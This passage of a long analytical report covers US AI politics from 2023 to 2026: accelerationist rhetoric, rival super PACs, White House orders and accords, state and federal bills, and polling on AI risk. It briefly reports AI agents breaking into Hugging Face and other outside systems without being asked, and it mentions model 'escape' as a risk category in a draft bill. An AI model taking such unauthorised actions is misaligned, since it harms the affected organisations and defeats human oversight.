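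Four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns about AI appeared after ChatGPT's launch. Pérez-Urbina suggests that they were a reaction against the safety-first mood of early 2023, which fits the accelerationists' own account. He also points to technical breakthroughs, a rush of investment and competition with China in the same period.

Pérez-Urbina compares two texts per person, which is too few to establish a trend, and he warns that the differences may reflect the audience. Pichai wrote the later piece for the Paris summit, an occasion that might have made anyone sound more enthusiastic. The study also leaves out social media posts, which make up most of what Musk has written. Its scoring subtracts one point for admitting a risk and adds two for proposing a technical solution, so a safety researcher who wrote that an AI system might escape and that engineers should build better monitoring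 would be classed as a believer in technology's supremacy. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that these texts affected any policy.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

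Sacks was right that Anthropic was encouraging state regulation, since the company had supported SB 53. But Amodei answered that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to use regulation against start-ups would have asked for a law that applied to them. Anthropic may still profit from a reputation for being careful, but that would not show that it was using regulation against start-ups.

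Two months later Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order fits Sacks's complaint, but the idea did not originate with him. Senators had already rejected a broad federal override of state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) mentions that vote and describes technology firms lobbying for another attempt. Companies with customers in every state have reason to prefer a single set of rules. By June 2026 the order faced legal threats and opposition from some of Trump's own supporters.

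Sacks left his post as AI czar in 2026. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September Sacks backed the idea of a slowdown and told the heads of AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Whether he meant this sincerely or as a taunt, it is consistent with his earlier position, because a company that slows down on its own imposes no rules on its rivals.

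### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the network copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of raising a very large sum, spending some of it on allies in both parties, and using the rest to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its affiliates include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

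The AI-backed super PAC sounded much milder in public than e/acc. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework". The super PAC's main rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

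Leading the Future chose as its first big target Alex Bores, a member of the New York legislature who had written the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals after the November elections, while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

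| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats and no particular record on AI. Its best-known victory is the Bores race, but Bores's supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did, so money alone cannot explain his defeat.

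Both networks spent mainly on primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can introduce an unknown candidate. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks in November. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays a report that American Mission and an allied fund had supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Trump had carried the state by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. The whole country was swinging to the Democrats, so it is hard to say what either network's money achieved.

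Leading the Future could succeed without winning many races if it frightened legislators into leaving AI alone. Sacha Haworth, who directs a group that campaigns for regulation, accused it of trying to frighten them, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Nobody can measure how many bills legislators decided not to write, but the threat did not deter everyone, since members of both parties introduced several bills on dangerous AI in July 2026, a month after Bores lost. In September Brockman withdrew from a plan to give the network another $25 million.

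### The White House in 2026

Trump's administration moved towards oversight in the first half of 2026 and away from it in the autumn. Anthropic briefed senior officials in April, and Lau and Frame report that officials grew more anxious about what the newest models could do to national security. In May the White House drafted an order on voluntary government reviews of new models before release, then shelved it, but in June Trump signed an order setting up such reviews. The government also placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and later lifted them. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

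By September 2026 the debate was about losing control of AI, and Trump called the warnings a "hoax". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes his promise that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry. He blamed the "Radical Left" for people's worries, which shifted the debate from AI to his political opponents.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia. In the one-page, voluntary accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, keep a team that checks the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee review the findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) treats the accord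 as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, although AI agents had broken into several outside systems in the meantime. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that at the ceremony Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In July 2023, Biden had obtained similar promises from seven companies, including promises to allow outside tests of new models. Trump's administration asked the industry for much the same commitments after rejecting the language of that period.

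On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the White House wanted to recognise the technology's "immense opportunity", and that an official still had to define the term. If it comes to mean any AI, a proposal to halt superintelligence may sound like a proposal to ban chatbots. The former AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

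In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, head of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Clayton had already rejected a pause because other countries were continuing to develop AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes his remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." One of his deputies on the task force, Scott Kupor, used to be managing partner at Andreessen's firm. Accelerationist investors now have the kind of access to government that they criticized effective altruists for having.

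The administration has taken some steps to oversee AI companies. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security incidents, and testimony from Anthropic executives. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for testing AI agents, such as keeping monitoring systems where the agents cannot reach them.

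### State laws and Congress

States have gone further. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors. These laws could supply some of the outside checking he rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but they do not restore that bill's other requirements. Illinois and New York also have laws on the safety of frontier AI. Republican-governed Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Meanwhile, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreement between competitors to slow down would break antitrust law.

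In Congress, much of the dispute is over whether federal rules should replace these state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. It would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft and put the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Sam Liccardo, a Californian Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and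 outside audits.

Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists Obernolte among the candidates Leading the Future supported in the June primaries, just as he was proposing audits and heavy fines. The super PAC's supporters could evidently accept some safety rules if federal law replaced the stricter state laws.

In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the bill would require registered evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The bill would also have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.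 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, said the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic promised to revise the language on state laws and to reconsider the thresholds.

The draft looks bad for Anthropic, but it does not fit Sacks's accusation very well. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would ask for stricter rules than those already in force. Like most large companies, Anthropic seems to have wanted a single set of rules it could accept.

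In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, but well short of the two-thirds needed to overrule a presidential veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and adding audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Wiener will be a member of the new House, as will Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

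### Ideology, China and commercial interest

Ideology, fear of China and commercial interest could each explain why the United States regulates AI so lightly. A politician can cite all three in one speech, but they lead to different decisions.

If accelerationist ideas drove policy, officials would resist controls on AI no matter who benefited from them. The administration probably had ideological reasons for removing "safety" from an institute's name, since the change earned no company any money. But it also restricted exports of two AI models and set up government reviews of new ones, which no consistent effective accelerationist (e/acc) would do. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) mentions a more ordinary belief that may matter more, "MAGA distaste for intervening in business", which a Republican can feel without having heard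 of e/acc.

Clayton and Houchin both appeal to competition with China, and the argument has some force, since rules that bind only American companies could help Chinese ones. But in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which developers use to train and run AI, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been delivered by then and Nvidia later stopped its shipments. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government that opposed any pause mainly because it feared losing to China would probably hesitate to sell China the hardware. Fear of China can also lead to more regulation,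 and members of both parties have used it to argue for stricter limits on chip exports.

Commercial interest explains more of these cases than the other two explanations do. It fits Altman's return, the chip sales and the campaign against state laws, and it helps explain the decisions of Newsom and Macron, neither of whom is an accelerationist. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. But companies want different things, as the contest between Leading the Future and Public First shows. Andreessen also seems to believe what he writes, and his investments do well if others believe it too, so nobody can cleanly separate his conviction from his financial interest.

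The next Congress will partly test how much party and ideology affect AI regulation. The companies will be just as rich and China just as strong a competitor, but committee leaders will have fewer objections to regulation. If Congress passes strict rules, party and ideology must have mattered a good deal. If it fails, the reason will be harder to identify, because Trump can still veto whatever it passes.

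## Effects on public opinion and political division

In July 2023, three months before Andreessen published his manifesto, 72 per cent of American voters in one poll wanted AI to develop more slowly. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted this with the technology industry, where asking for a slowdown had been "practically taboo" earlier that year. Polls show little sign that support for a slowdown dropped over the next three years, as it should have if words like "decel" had persuaded people outside the industry.

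### Polls on the pace of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution, sponsored the July 2023 poll, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A sponsor can choose wording that suits it, but pollsters without that interest have found similar majorities. Three of them asked whether AI is moving too fast: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), an Economist/YouGov poll in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Others, including Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Public First's survey for Politico, asked what developers should do. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico results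 by how people voted in 2024.

| Date | Poll | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov for AIPI, 1,001 voters | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Axios |
| February 2026 | Pew, US adults | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly | Pew Research Center |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | 48% pause, 31% continue | Blaze Media |
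| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac, US adults | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| October 2026 (published) | AP-NORC, US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

The questions differ too much for the rows to form a trend. Public First asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already good enough, and continuing, for large benefits. Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down. News that "nearly 8 in 10" Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI spread online that autumn, and Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 77 per cent, but fewer than half of those people wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September, likewise found that very few people wanted to end AI development. Most of the public seems closer to Amodei's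 proposal to pace frontier AI development than to Yudkowsky's proposal to halt it.

In a 2025 Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults, 77 per cent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025). This wording hardly leaves room for disagreement, since few people would choose to get it wrong.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" may worry about very different things. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*.

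### Polls on extinction

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. The total was 43 per cent when YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults that November. By late 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs.

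That last drop is the best sign in the polls that accelerationists might have persuaded people. It is too large to be sampling error alone, and it came in the year after Andreessen's manifesto and Altman's return to OpenAI. But a simpler explanation is that millions of people had spent another year using chatbots without obvious harm. Also, the people most likely to have come across words such as "doomer" were those who said they knew a great deal about AI, yet 49 per cent of them were concerned about extinction.

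The drop also did not last, as YouGov found concern about extinction rising again after March 2025. Gallup (2026) shows a similar dip on a broader question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

In 2026 the estimates of how many Americans fear extinction ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, largely because of the wording:

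- In late May and early June, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports.
- In September, 63 per cent of adults told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.
- That autumn the pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival".
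- Quinnipiac found 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might well be concerned about it and agree that AI "could" pose a threat, but would not call extinction likely. The polls therefore do not show that the share of people who expect human extinction doubled over the summer, though they do show that the idea has spread beyond the people who used to discuss it on mailing lists.

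### What experiments on framing can show

Polls record what people think after hearing all kinds of arguments. To find out how a particular way of presenting AI affects opinion, researchers have to show different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint, which Gebru and Torres also make, that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI is doing now. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a cause of present harm, or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more in any case.

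This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both worries at once, but weaker evidence about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets, so warnings about extinction could still crowd out other subjects in news coverage and funding.

The evidence about competition with China comes mostly from questions that ask people to choose between speed and care. In a June 2024 AIPI poll, reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question said the careful approach would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which also made it attractive to people worried about China. But *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result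 from a pollster that, unlike AIPI, does not advocate caution about AI. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Shor's autumn poll came closer to an experiment. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI even after being "primed" about the risk from China, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The argument about China therefore did not destroy support for regulation, but finding out whether it reduced support would also require answers from similar voters who heard nothing about China. If, for example, 85 per cent of those voters wanted action and 65 per cent of the primed voters did, the argument would have changed many minds and still left a large majority.

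CBS found that most Americans want AI to slow down and also think the United States must develop it faster than China. Both could happen if both countries slowed down. If only the United States slowed down, people would have to give up one of these wishes. A poll question about only one of them will therefore make the public look more decided than it is.

None of these polls tested the word "doomer", and Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the description of the person giving it. In an inexpensive experiment, researchers could show everyone the same warning, attribute it to "an AI researcher" for half the participants and "an AI doomer" for the rest, and ask how much they trusted the speaker. They could also test the label "Luddite" on someone who wants a pause. The effect might depend on the audience, since "doomer" can only discredit a speaker among people who think badly of doomers.

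### The attack on Sam Altman's house

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack containing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about existential risk online and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. They reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued.

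PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Some critics nevertheless blamed the safety movement, and in particular Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*. In it, he proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and said that countries should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres.

Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI, invited one of these critics, the investor Steven Balik, to debate the question that week. Shapira recalled that Andreessen had seized on the word "airstrikes" in 2023 as proof that the movement was violent. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, which can involve force as a last resort. Balik called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", but also said he was mostly "full of hot air". Balik thought AI companies and their critics had both frightened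 people with talk of singularities when they should have explained what the technology was for.

Shapira is right about the article. A person can support armed enforcement of a treaty and oppose private violence, just as most people who want armed police do not want their neighbours to make arrests. It is harder to say whether telling people that everyone will die makes violence more likely, whatever the speaker recommends. Transformer suggests that a young man who believed this might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. He would be wrong even on his own assumptions, because OpenAI and its competitors would have carried on without Altman. But a warning that reaches millions of people will reach some who reason badly. That is a reason to condemn violence clearly and often, as PauseAI did, though it does not show that the warning is false.

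The loudest approval of the attack came from outside the safety movement. Transformer quotes Reddit and Instagram users who joked about it or asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail, some under their own names. A few comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but they resemble the reaction to the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024, which had nothing to do with AI. Brian Merchant connected the approval with a belief that AI executives are uniquely powerful and almost unaccountable. People who feel this way may never have read Yudkowsky.

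### The break-in, the resignations and the backlash

The break-in at Hugging Face gave the public a concrete example of AI agents doing harm that nobody had asked for. The company disclosed it on 16 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and his warning spread much further than the technical reports.

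Politicians responded quickly. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get legislators' attention, said that a Washington meeting planned for one representative drew about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. According to Mowshowitz, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had already changed his mind after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where the witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of two organisations that test AI systems. A sympathetic observer who watched the whole hearing reported that one senator asked whether Congress should simply ban AI systems from building better versions of themselves.

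Ordinary Americans changed their priorities more than their opinions of AI. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people about 39 political issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance. In the autumn Shor put it 22nd, about level with crime, and said that its importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. But in September 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, before the break-in and the resignations.

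The AI boosters who attacked Coxon's resignation as a plot could point out that some groups that spread his message had ties to effective altruism, which already had a poor reputation in politics. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator, while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". Elsewhere, the usual response is "Who are you guys?", according to the founder of a programme for makers of AI safety videos.

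That last remark may explain why these attacks had so little visible effect on the polls. Calling someone an effective altruist influences congressional staff and investors, who know the term and may already dislike it, but a truck driver worried about his job has no reason to care. Mowshowitz thinks the attacks brought "diminishing returns" even in Washington, though he agrees with the people under attack and so is not neutral.

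Polls gave very different figures for how much AI influenced votes in the November elections. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, cite a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both results could be right if Buchanan counted only the main reason for each vote and the other poll let people name many major factors. More people named the cost of living and corruption than AI, and Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, even though a clear effect would have suited the Center.

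Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballots. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed planning rules. The ballots are also weak evidence that voters fear extinction from AI, since a large building that uses local water and raises electricity bills could be unpopular whatever its computers did. At a post-election webinar that Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who had advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters were not angry about any one use of AI but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

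### Has AI become a party issue?

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warned in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had promoted doubts about science. If that happened, AI could become a subject on which people took their opinions from their party. The party figures allow a rough test:

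| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (July 2023) | 75% | 78% | WIOD's *Poll* (2023) |
| A careful approach is better than racing to be first (June 2024) | 75% | 75% | TIME |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (2026) | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (September 2026)* | 72% | 61% | Blaze Media |
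| Pause development (September 2026)* | 58% | 44% | Blaze Media |
| AI is developing too fast (October 2026) | About three-quarters | About half | Los Angeles Times |

*By vote in the 2024 presidential election.

The parties agreed almost exactly in 2023 and 2024, but by late 2026 there was a gap. Some of it may come from changes in questions and pollsters, and CBS found in September that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. But several separate polls show a gap wide enough that Baum's fear now looks at least partly justified. The parties differ more on the pace of AI and on regulation than on the danger itself. In Public First's poll, 17 per cent of each side said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

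Even so, more Trump voters wanted to pause AI than wanted to continue, by 44 per cent to 40. Nearly half of them also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the survey. Trump says much the same thing. Republicans who follow politics may be taking their cue from him, or may distrust regulation, as many did before anyone asked them about AI. Either explanation accounts for the gap without assuming that the word "doomer" had any effect. Polling Republicans under a president who wants a slowdown, or Democrats under a president from their own party who opposes one, could help distinguish the two explanations.

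Trump's opinion counts for less outside the United States, and Public First found caution spread more evenly across parties there. Between 45 and 51 per cent of people in each of the six countries it surveyed wanted a pause. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, adds that majorities in several of these countries would accept their own country falling behind if that made AI safer, though this is easier to accept in a country that is already behind.

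Each American party is also divided within itself. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Earlier that month, Sanders had proposed a law to ban superintelligence, an idea Trump rejected.

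Many writers on the left doubt that AI's abilities are much to fear. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples from four left-leaning magazines that all describe language models as machines that rearrange text or predict the next word. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls them "spicy autocomplete". On this view, talk of superintelligence is mainly advertising, and people who fear superintelligence have been taken in by it. This criticism is almost the reverse of the charge of Luddism, because it accuses cautious people of believing too much in technology, but it can also make a warning look like a sign of bad judgment.

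Transformer compares these writers to conservatives who used to dismiss climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the air. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since scientists had measured global warming and there is no comparable measurement for extinction from AI. But it identifies a real mistake, which is to assume that how a system produces its output determines what the output can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on language models, and they would have done the same damage whether or not they understood anything.

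Other people on the left have moved towards Sanders's position. In *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026), the climate campaigner Bill McKibben urged Democrats to campaign on the danger. David Sirota, a journalist who once wrote speeches for Sanders and helped to create the film *Don't Look Up*, told Shapira in *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI* that the threat from superintelligence should be "front of mind". He called Trump's efforts to deregulate AI insane. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Sirota said that his optimism wrestled with his pessimism and added, "I ultimately am not a doomer".
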